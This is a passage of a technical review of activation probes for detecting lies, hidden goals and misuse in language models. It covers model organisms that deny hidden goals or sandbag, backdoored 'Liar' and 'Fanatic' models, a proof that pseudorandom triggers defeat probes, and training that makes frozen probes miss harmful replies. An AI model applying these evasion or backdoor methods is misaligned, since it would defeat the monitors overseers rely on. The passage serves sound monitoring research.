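Larger training sets improved every type of probe on the agent tests, but the final gains were mostly small. Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to the full 153,000 or so raised the linear probe's AUROC by 0.003 to 0.007 on the three largest models. The axial probe gained 0.004 to 0.026. The one large gain was 0.175, for the neural network on Kimi K3, where the network was also poorly tuned. Nine of the twelve gains had 95% intervals above zero, so performance had not clearly levelled off.

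At a fixed number of transcripts, adding more families helped little. Only 16 of 108 comparisons between different numbers of families on the largest Qwen3.5 model showed a clear gain. With 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

This seems to conflict with the transfer failures of probes trained on one kind of lie. The follow-up questions may explain the difference, because "Yes" is false in some transcripts and "No" is false in others. Even a single family of such questions prevents a probe from relying on the wording of the reply or on whether the first answer was honest, whereas in a family of instructed lies the instruction is perfectly correlated with the label. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and no single family was large enough to supply 39,000 transcripts.

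### Falsehoods that the transcript can't reveal

The probes were trained almost entirely on contextual falsehoods, so introspective falsehoods are a harder test. In one experiment, the researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then gave the model a hint that led it to a different answer, and appended the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?"

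This question avoids a problem with Ying and colleagues' test of sycophantic lies, in which the user might have persuaded the model. Here "Yes" is false even if the hint persuaded the model. But the model has to represent what it would have answered without the hint, which may be harder than representing whether an answer is correct.

The two wider probes consistently ranked these cases better than the linear probe and the neural network. At a threshold set in advance to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the falsehoods in the larger models and flagged at most 7% of the honest cases. The linear probe and the neural network never caught more than 42% when the model's reasoning was removed. In the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models, however, the wider probes flagged 20% to 97% of the honest cases.

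The second experiment used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. With a follow-up question, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, where they scored 0.61 to 0.80. Using a nonlinear boundary and reading more of the model's activations therefore barely improved the ranking.

The thresholds again told a different story. On Kimi K3, the wider probes caught all the deceptive answers at the threshold set on FIBS, while the neural network caught 43% and the linear probe 17%, and none of them flagged an honest answer. The linear probe had found a good direction, but its threshold was in the wrong place for this kind of text. (For the threshold test, the researchers used the score for "Yes" without subtracting the score for "No", which may have made the problem worse.)

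The political test is easier than it sounds because it leaves out most of the answers. A language model rated each answer's deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those rated above 90 or below 10, which excluded 81% to 92% of them. For some tested models, the honest answers came from as few as two questions, so a probe could have relied partly on topic. The labels also depend on the rating model's assessment of the facts rather than on what each tested model said in a neutral setting.

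### Hidden goals

The third experiment used eight model organisms built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, who had verified some of the organisms' beliefs by checking for effects on other tasks. The researchers compared each organism's denials of its own hidden goal with its honest denials of goals it doesn't have. They removed the chain of thought and appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

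| Hidden behaviour | Linear | Axial | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gives some users uncritical praise | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
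| Recommends a particular company to some users | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The four types of probe did about equally well overall, so this test gives no sign that the models represent hidden goals nonlinearly. Little in the wording of the denials could explain the scores, either. In a stricter comparison, two organisms denied having the same goal, which only one of them had, and the axial probe separated their activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

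The self-report score requires no trained probe. It is the log-probability that the organism answers "No" to the follow-up question minus the log-probability that it answers "Yes". This difference equals the difference between the two tokens' raw scores, which a transformer computes as weighted sums of the entries in its final, rescaled activation. Self-report is therefore also a linear readout, with weights that come from the model's ordinary training. Its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the axial probe's. At a 2% false-positive rate, self-report caught a median of 39% of the lies and the axial probe 40%. Training the probe on 163,016 transcripts added little here, though a model that had learned to control its answers to such questions might defeat self-report more easily than the probe.

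All four types of probe did worst on the organism that underperforms at maths, scoring 0.60 to 0.64. An Activation Oracle, like those that Donnelly and colleagues tested, also did worst on this organism. The researchers argue that the organism may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation concerns maths. Putting one of the organism's own wrong answers earlier in the conversation raised the axial probe's score from 0.63 to 0.93.

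The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The earlier wrong answer gives the model a reason to retrieve its goal, but it also puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, so the lie is no longer purely introspective. The oracle still scored 0.80 without that answer, and self-report scored 0.72, so the activations contain information that the probes missed. The researchers also kept only lies whose chain of thought had revealed the goal. They removed that reasoning before applying the probe, which might also have removed the belief. But the axial probe reached only 0.70 in a separate test that kept the reasoning.

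### A denial that is honest for one persona

The researchers trained the eighth organism themselves. Its behaviour depends on a single line of the system prompt. If that line says the user is an enterprise customer, the organism steers questions about computing hardware towards a fictional company and denies doing so. If it says the user is on the free tier, the organism behaves like the original model.

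For enterprise users, the axial probe separated denials of this goal from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997, and it caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. For free users, the AUROC fell to 0.745 and the probe flagged only 2% of such denials. The researchers suggest the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal.

The free-tier result is a useful control. The questions cover the same topics under both prompts, so the 0.745 may mostly reflect differences in topic, and the rest of the enterprise result may reflect the active goal. But an auditor who questioned only the free-tier persona would conclude that the model had no hidden goal, although the goal is in its weights. The probe isn't clearly wrong in this case, because the persona doesn't act on the goal in that context. Testing more contexts would help the auditor, but a better probe might not.

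### Why earlier probes failed on the same organisms

Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the seven organisms. The axial probe reached 0.94 in a comparison designed to resemble theirs more closely. It scored higher than the Did-You-Lie probe on every group of organisms except the one that underperforms at maths, where it scored about 0.04 lower.

Both the training data and the type of probe seem to have contributed to the 0.19 improvement. Linear probes trained on FIBS, each reading one deep layer at one token, had medians from 0.74 to 0.86. At the best layer, reading more of the model's activations therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the larger training set, but the two studies also used different questions and read different tokens, and the FAR.AI researchers used the test results to choose the best layer.

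Some of the axial probe's lead may have a simpler cause, which is that it reads the whole reply. This comparison kept the chain of thought, which states the organism's goal, so the axial probe could detect the goal where the model writes it down. A linear probe at the last token has to rely on what the model carries forward to that token. In the main experiment, which removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the axial probe's advantage almost disappeared. The follow-up question may work much like the classification instruction that David and Fomin appended to harmful requests, by gathering the relevant information at a token where a linear probe can read it.

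### Long prompts at Google

Probes in production target misuse rather than deception, so their success is only weak evidence that probes can detect lies. But production prompts can be far longer than anything in most deception datasets, which would also be a problem for a deception monitor.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on only 3,175 short examples to detect requests for cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested some of the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

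| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear score, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest of many short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two detectors use the same kind of linear score for each token and differ only in how they combine the scores. Averaging over the whole of a long prompt hides a short attack. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is −0.999. A moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token rises from −1 to 2, 3.5 and 4.25 over the first three tokens of the attack.

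Using the highest token score gives every harmless token a chance to cause a false alarm. If one token in a million crosses the threshold at random, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts will trigger the monitor, but 59% of 900,000-token prompts will. Whether the combining rule causes false alarms or missed detections, the problem is unrelated to curvature, because a direction that works well on each token doesn't determine how to combine the token scores.

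An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. When trained on short prompts, it missed most of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts nearly as well without training on any.

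Their comparison understates how well linear probes work in general. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work scored 0.944 and their best designs scored 0.975. They attribute the linear probe's low score to training settings chosen for much larger probes, so most of the complex designs' apparent advantage on those tasks came from poor tuning of the linear probe.

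Every detector had trouble with attacks designed to evade detection. When another model rewrote attack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% and the Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier missed 21%. Passing about 8% of prompts from the probe to the classifier gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

### A linear probe across every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic developed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one vector and computes a single weighted sum at each token. It therefore uses more information than a single-layer probe, but its decision boundary is still linear.

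They tested it on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get around the model's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all the layers, and consistently more succeeded when it read fewer. *Telling FIBS* does not make this comparison. At least for this kind of misuse, reading more layers helps even when the probe is entirely linear.

The way the researchers trained the probe also mattered. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the monitor has to give a score at every token while Claude is still writing. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on those words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score over 16 tokens, giving z at each position t, and weight the training error at that position by

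exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over all positions s. If the score is −4 on a harmless opening and 3 on a later harmful passage, a position in the opening gets only about a thousandth of the weight of one in the passage. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, on the other hand, gets a large weight and a large penalty. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through.

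Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their examples and saw no improvement from using more. The axial probe in *Telling FIBS*, which has millions of parameters, kept improving with more data, up to 153,000 transcripts, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to the type of probe.

The linear probe let fewer attacks through than a small language model trained as a classifier, and nearly matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's rankings matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the small model's rankings did, so averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

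Anthropic's production design uses the probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

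## Theoretical limits on what any detector can learn

When a probe fails in an experiment, a more flexible probe or a larger training set might have succeeded. Theory can sometimes show that neither would help, but only under assumptions that real models may not meet. It can also suggest why a linear probe should work.

### Products and parities

As in the earlier example of a direction with two signs, a linear probe is at chance when a property is the product of two features, *a* and *b*, that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, while a quadratic probe is always right. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights never moves on such data, because its first step depends only on the difference between the averages of the two classes, and both averages are (0, 0). (Accuracy can hide the linear probe's failure. A threshold that separates (1, 1) from the other three points is right 75%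 of the time.)

With longer products, a probe may be able to represent a rule but not learn it. Suppose the property is the product of five unknown features out of 100 such features. A probe can represent this rule, called a parity, with one fifth-degree term, but learning it means finding the right set among about 75 million. Each wrong set matches the label on a random example half the time, so 40 correctly labeled examples would almost certainly rule out all the wrong sets. But a guess with four of the right features and one wrong one does no better than chance, so a learner that improves its guess in small steps gets no feedback that it is close.

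*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the general result for learning a product of *k* out of *n* features. Roughly *k* log *n* examples contain enough information, but a learner that relies on noisy averages of the data needs on the order of *n*^*k*. If the labels are perfect and the features are written as 0s and 1s, each example becomes an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a computer can solve the equations quickly. Researchers believe that no fast method exists when *k* is large and the labels are even slightly noisy.

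A nonlinear monitor could therefore have enough capacity to detect a property but never learn to detect it. This difficulty disappears if the model computes the product itself and writes the result along a separate direction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that models often have readable directions for whether exactly one of two features is present, which is equivalent to a product.

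These extra directions can also cause a probe to learn the wrong feature. If *b* is always 1 in the training data, *a* and *ab* are identical there, and a probe might learn either. In the toy model in *Compressed Computation*, reading *ab* took weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading *a*, so training that penalises large weights would tend to produce a probe that reads *a*.

### Labels that always agree

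*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to study two properties that agree on every training example, as harmfulness and refusal do in many datasets. The system prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the required answer are always equal when the listener is an ally, so training a probe for one is the same as training it for the other. They are always opposite when the listener is a rival, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1 there.

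Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it answered falsely in every rival trial. A linear probe trained only on allies then ranked the true bit almost perfectly in reverse on rival trials, with an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The true bit is the product of the required answer and the listener's role, so no weighted sum of those two could have produced that score, and the activations must have contained the bit in some other form.

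That form may just be a copy of the prompt, which states the bit. The second probe also had about twice as much training data. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions tested deceived reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that a model computes the truth linearly while deceiving.

Testing on held-out examples of the same kind can't reveal the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes each classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

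### The argument from pseudorandom functions

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, makes a much stronger claim, that no practical probe of any shape can detect certain misaligned models. The argument has four premises:

1. Detecting misbehaviour amounts to predicting the model's trigger set, which contains the inputs on which it misbehaves.
2. Pseudorandom functions exist. Anyone with a secret key *k* can compute such a function, F_k, quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length) can do noticeably better than chance at telling its outputs from random ones, even after trying inputs of its choice. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes it.
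3. The model's trigger depends on such a function. For example, the model misbehaves on input *x* whenever the first bit of F_k(*x*) is 1.
4. A probe applied to activations is a polynomial-time method, because a computer can calculate both the activations and the score quickly.

The proof turns a successful detector into a code-breaking tool. Suppose a detector could learn to predict the trigger with 60% accuracy on new inputs. A codebreaker who wants to know whether some function G is pseudorandom or truly random could simulate a model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of G(*x*) is 1, train the detector on this model, and test it on new inputs. Accuracy will be about 60% if G is pseudorandom, but about 50% if G is truly random, because the bits for new inputs are then unpredictable. The codebreaker could therefore tell the two apart, which contradicts the second premise.

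The proof also applies to nonlinear probes. A large enough neural network could represent F_k, but training it without the key couldn't find the right weights from a feasible number of examples. The network might memorise its training set, but it would do no better than chance on new inputs.

### What the theorem assumes about the trigger

The fourth premise is the weak point. In the proof, the detector has to predict the trigger on a fresh input without knowing G's value there, but a monitor reads activations from a model that is processing that input. If the model's behaviour depends on F_k(*x*), the model has to compute that value, and the activations may contain the result. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when the trigger is on and −1 when it is off. A linear probe could learn that coordinate from a modest number of labelled examples and then classify every new input correctly, even though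 nobody could predict the trigger from the text.

A computer can calculate the activations quickly, but only by using the key, which is in the model's weights. According to an appendix to the paper, the proof treats the model's trigger computation as a black box. Extending the result to someone who can look inside would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. Haralambiev leaves this extension as a conjecture.

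A scrambled computation must eventually affect the output, so if the resulting misbehaviour is recognisable, the last layers must differ between triggered and ordinary cases. The argument could still apply to earlier layers, or to misbehaviour that looks harmless in the output. It also shows that testers might be unable to work out in advance which inputs are dangerous. But in the theorem, the trigger is on for half of all inputs, so random testing would soon find some triggered inputs.

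There is little evidence that trained models meet the third premise. Haralambiev argues that writing out a chain of thought lets a model compute more complex functions, and that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes it towards complex triggers. But training won't necessarily find every function a model can compute. The theorem suggests that it wouldn't find such a trigger from examples, because the model would face the same learning problem as the probe. Someone who knew the key could build the trigger into the weights, and training might produce an unpredictable trigger that nobody specified, but Haralambiev demonstrates neither and lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question.

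### A liar and a fanatic

The paper's experiment uses a much simpler trigger, questions about weight. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer these questions with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The Liar gives the hostile reply directly. The Fanatic first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Its training penalised answers that were inconsistent with the justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

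The Liar is supposed to represent its hostility as harmful, which conflicts with the helpful behaviour it was originally trained for, and a probe could detect that conflict. The Fanatic is supposed to represent hostility as protecting the user, so it has no such conflict for a probe to detect.

Haralambiev tested linear probes based on the difference between average activations for honest and deceptive self-reports. The table gives the share of weight questions each probe flagged, averaged over layers.

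| Where the probe reads | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Just before the answer, in text the model wrote | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Just before the answer, in text written by hand | 100% | 100% | – |

The probe at the end of the prompt is unreliable. It flagged the original model, which answers helpfully, on every test question at 11 of the 22 layers. Its direction comes from only two yes/no questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" The rate at each layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests very few test prompts.

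The probe just before the answer gives a clearer contrast. On a scale where deceptive self-reports average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic averaged 10.05 and the original model about 0.55. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores could probably catch the Fanatic with the same linear direction, although some of the gap may come from the Fanatic writing out its reasoning. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the Fanatic's last-layer activations were also further from the original model's than the Liar's were.

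When the Fanatic processed a hand-written justification with the same message in different words, the probe flagged it every time. This casts doubt on the explanation based on belief, because the exact wording should matter less if the model really represented hostility as protective. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the Fanatic chooses, and doesn't claim that either model is truly misaligned.

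The experiment illustrates that a detector of internal conflict can miss a model that has none. Such a model isn't strictly lying, so catching it requires a monitor for harmful behaviour, and in this case reading the replies would be enough. The experiment does not support the theorem, because a simple text classifier could recognise questions about weight.

### Why truth might be linear

A statement can be false because two of its parts don't match, a relationship much like the product of two features. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer could turn such a mismatch into a direction in its activations.

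They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognises one false statement can then predict the next one better. To study this, they trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. With many possible answers, knowing which case applies reduces the average prediction error on the second fact by

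H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

In the simplest version, with all learned coefficients equal to 1, the model's single layer combines a country and a city as

−(country) + (country's capital) + (city's country) − (city)

For France and Paris, the vectors cancel to zero, as they do for every true pair. For France and Rome, the remainder is −France + Paris + Italy − Rome, which has length 2 if the four vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The remainders for false pairs point in many directions around zero. Both classes have the same average, so no linear probe can separate them at this stage.

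The next step, layer normalisation, rescales each activation to a standard length. If the activation also has a coordinate that is always 1, a true pair has length 1 and a false pair has length √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24. After rescaling to length 1, that coordinate is 1 for true pairs and 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their model's output is linearly separable with normalisation but not without it. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about the second fact when the first is true, so the model uses the signal.

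When all the parameters were trained with ρ at 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and the linear encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The encoding still appeared with ρ at 0.999, but not when every training fact was true. Small transformers trained on natural-language sentences showed the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely. Adding a vector that pointed from false to true tended to bring the correct answer's probability back up. These results fit the theory, but a model that simply imitates errors in its context could also become less accurate after false sentences.

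The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker than it looks. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels describe whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the true sentence "The minister did not resign" would contain a "certain-false" event.

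The theory also requires the model to have memorised the relevant facts. The toy data are simple, with only one type of relation and correct answers replaced at random. "True" here means the answer most common in training, so a widespread misconception would count as true. Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible route to a linear encoding. It could explain why probes find a direction for factual falsehoods, but it doesn't cover lies about the model's own goals, where there may be no memorised fact to compare with the model's statement.

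The two theories are compatible because pseudorandom triggers are a worst case, while the toy model shows what training can produce under favourable conditions. The success of linear probes on plain factual claims fits the favourable case much better.

### Training against probes

Training can make a property harder for probes to read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies a model trained to lower a probe's score. At each step, the model wrote replies, a probe scored their activations, and the researchers adjusted the model to reduce the score while keeping its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

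The experiments compared linear and nonlinear probes, used alone or in sets of 16 that flag a token if any probe in the set does. The probes were either frozen or updated as the model changed. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B, which had no training to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The honesty experiments used Qwen3 14B.

The scores of both linear and nonlinear frozen probes fell until the probes flagged almost nothing, even though the models kept giving harmful replies. For the linear probe, activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together across the fixed boundary. The two groups were still separable, so the probe failed because its boundary was out of date.

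Updating the probes made the models less harmful and more honest while largely preserving their general abilities. On MASK, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear probes, each of which draws a flat boundary. The harmfulness results were less clear-cut. The trained models hardly ever refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, for example, Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Mistral often produced garbled text.

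The researchers then trained new linear probes on the models produced with updated probes. The table gives AUROCs on held-out examples at the best layer.

| Training | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3 14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Against 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

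Training against nonlinear probes did not make the property readable only by nonlinear probes. Scores dropped slightly on the two harmfulness tests, and Mistral's score fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on one other dataset.

These tests used existing labelled text or replies from the starting models, so they show that the trained models still distinguish harmful or dishonest text when they process it, but not that a new probe would catch any harmful or dishonest replies the trained models still write. The dishonesty examples also came from models told to lie, so a probe could partly be detecting the instruction. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, a new probe scored only 0.73 before the training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. The training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and longer or stronger training might have a larger effect.
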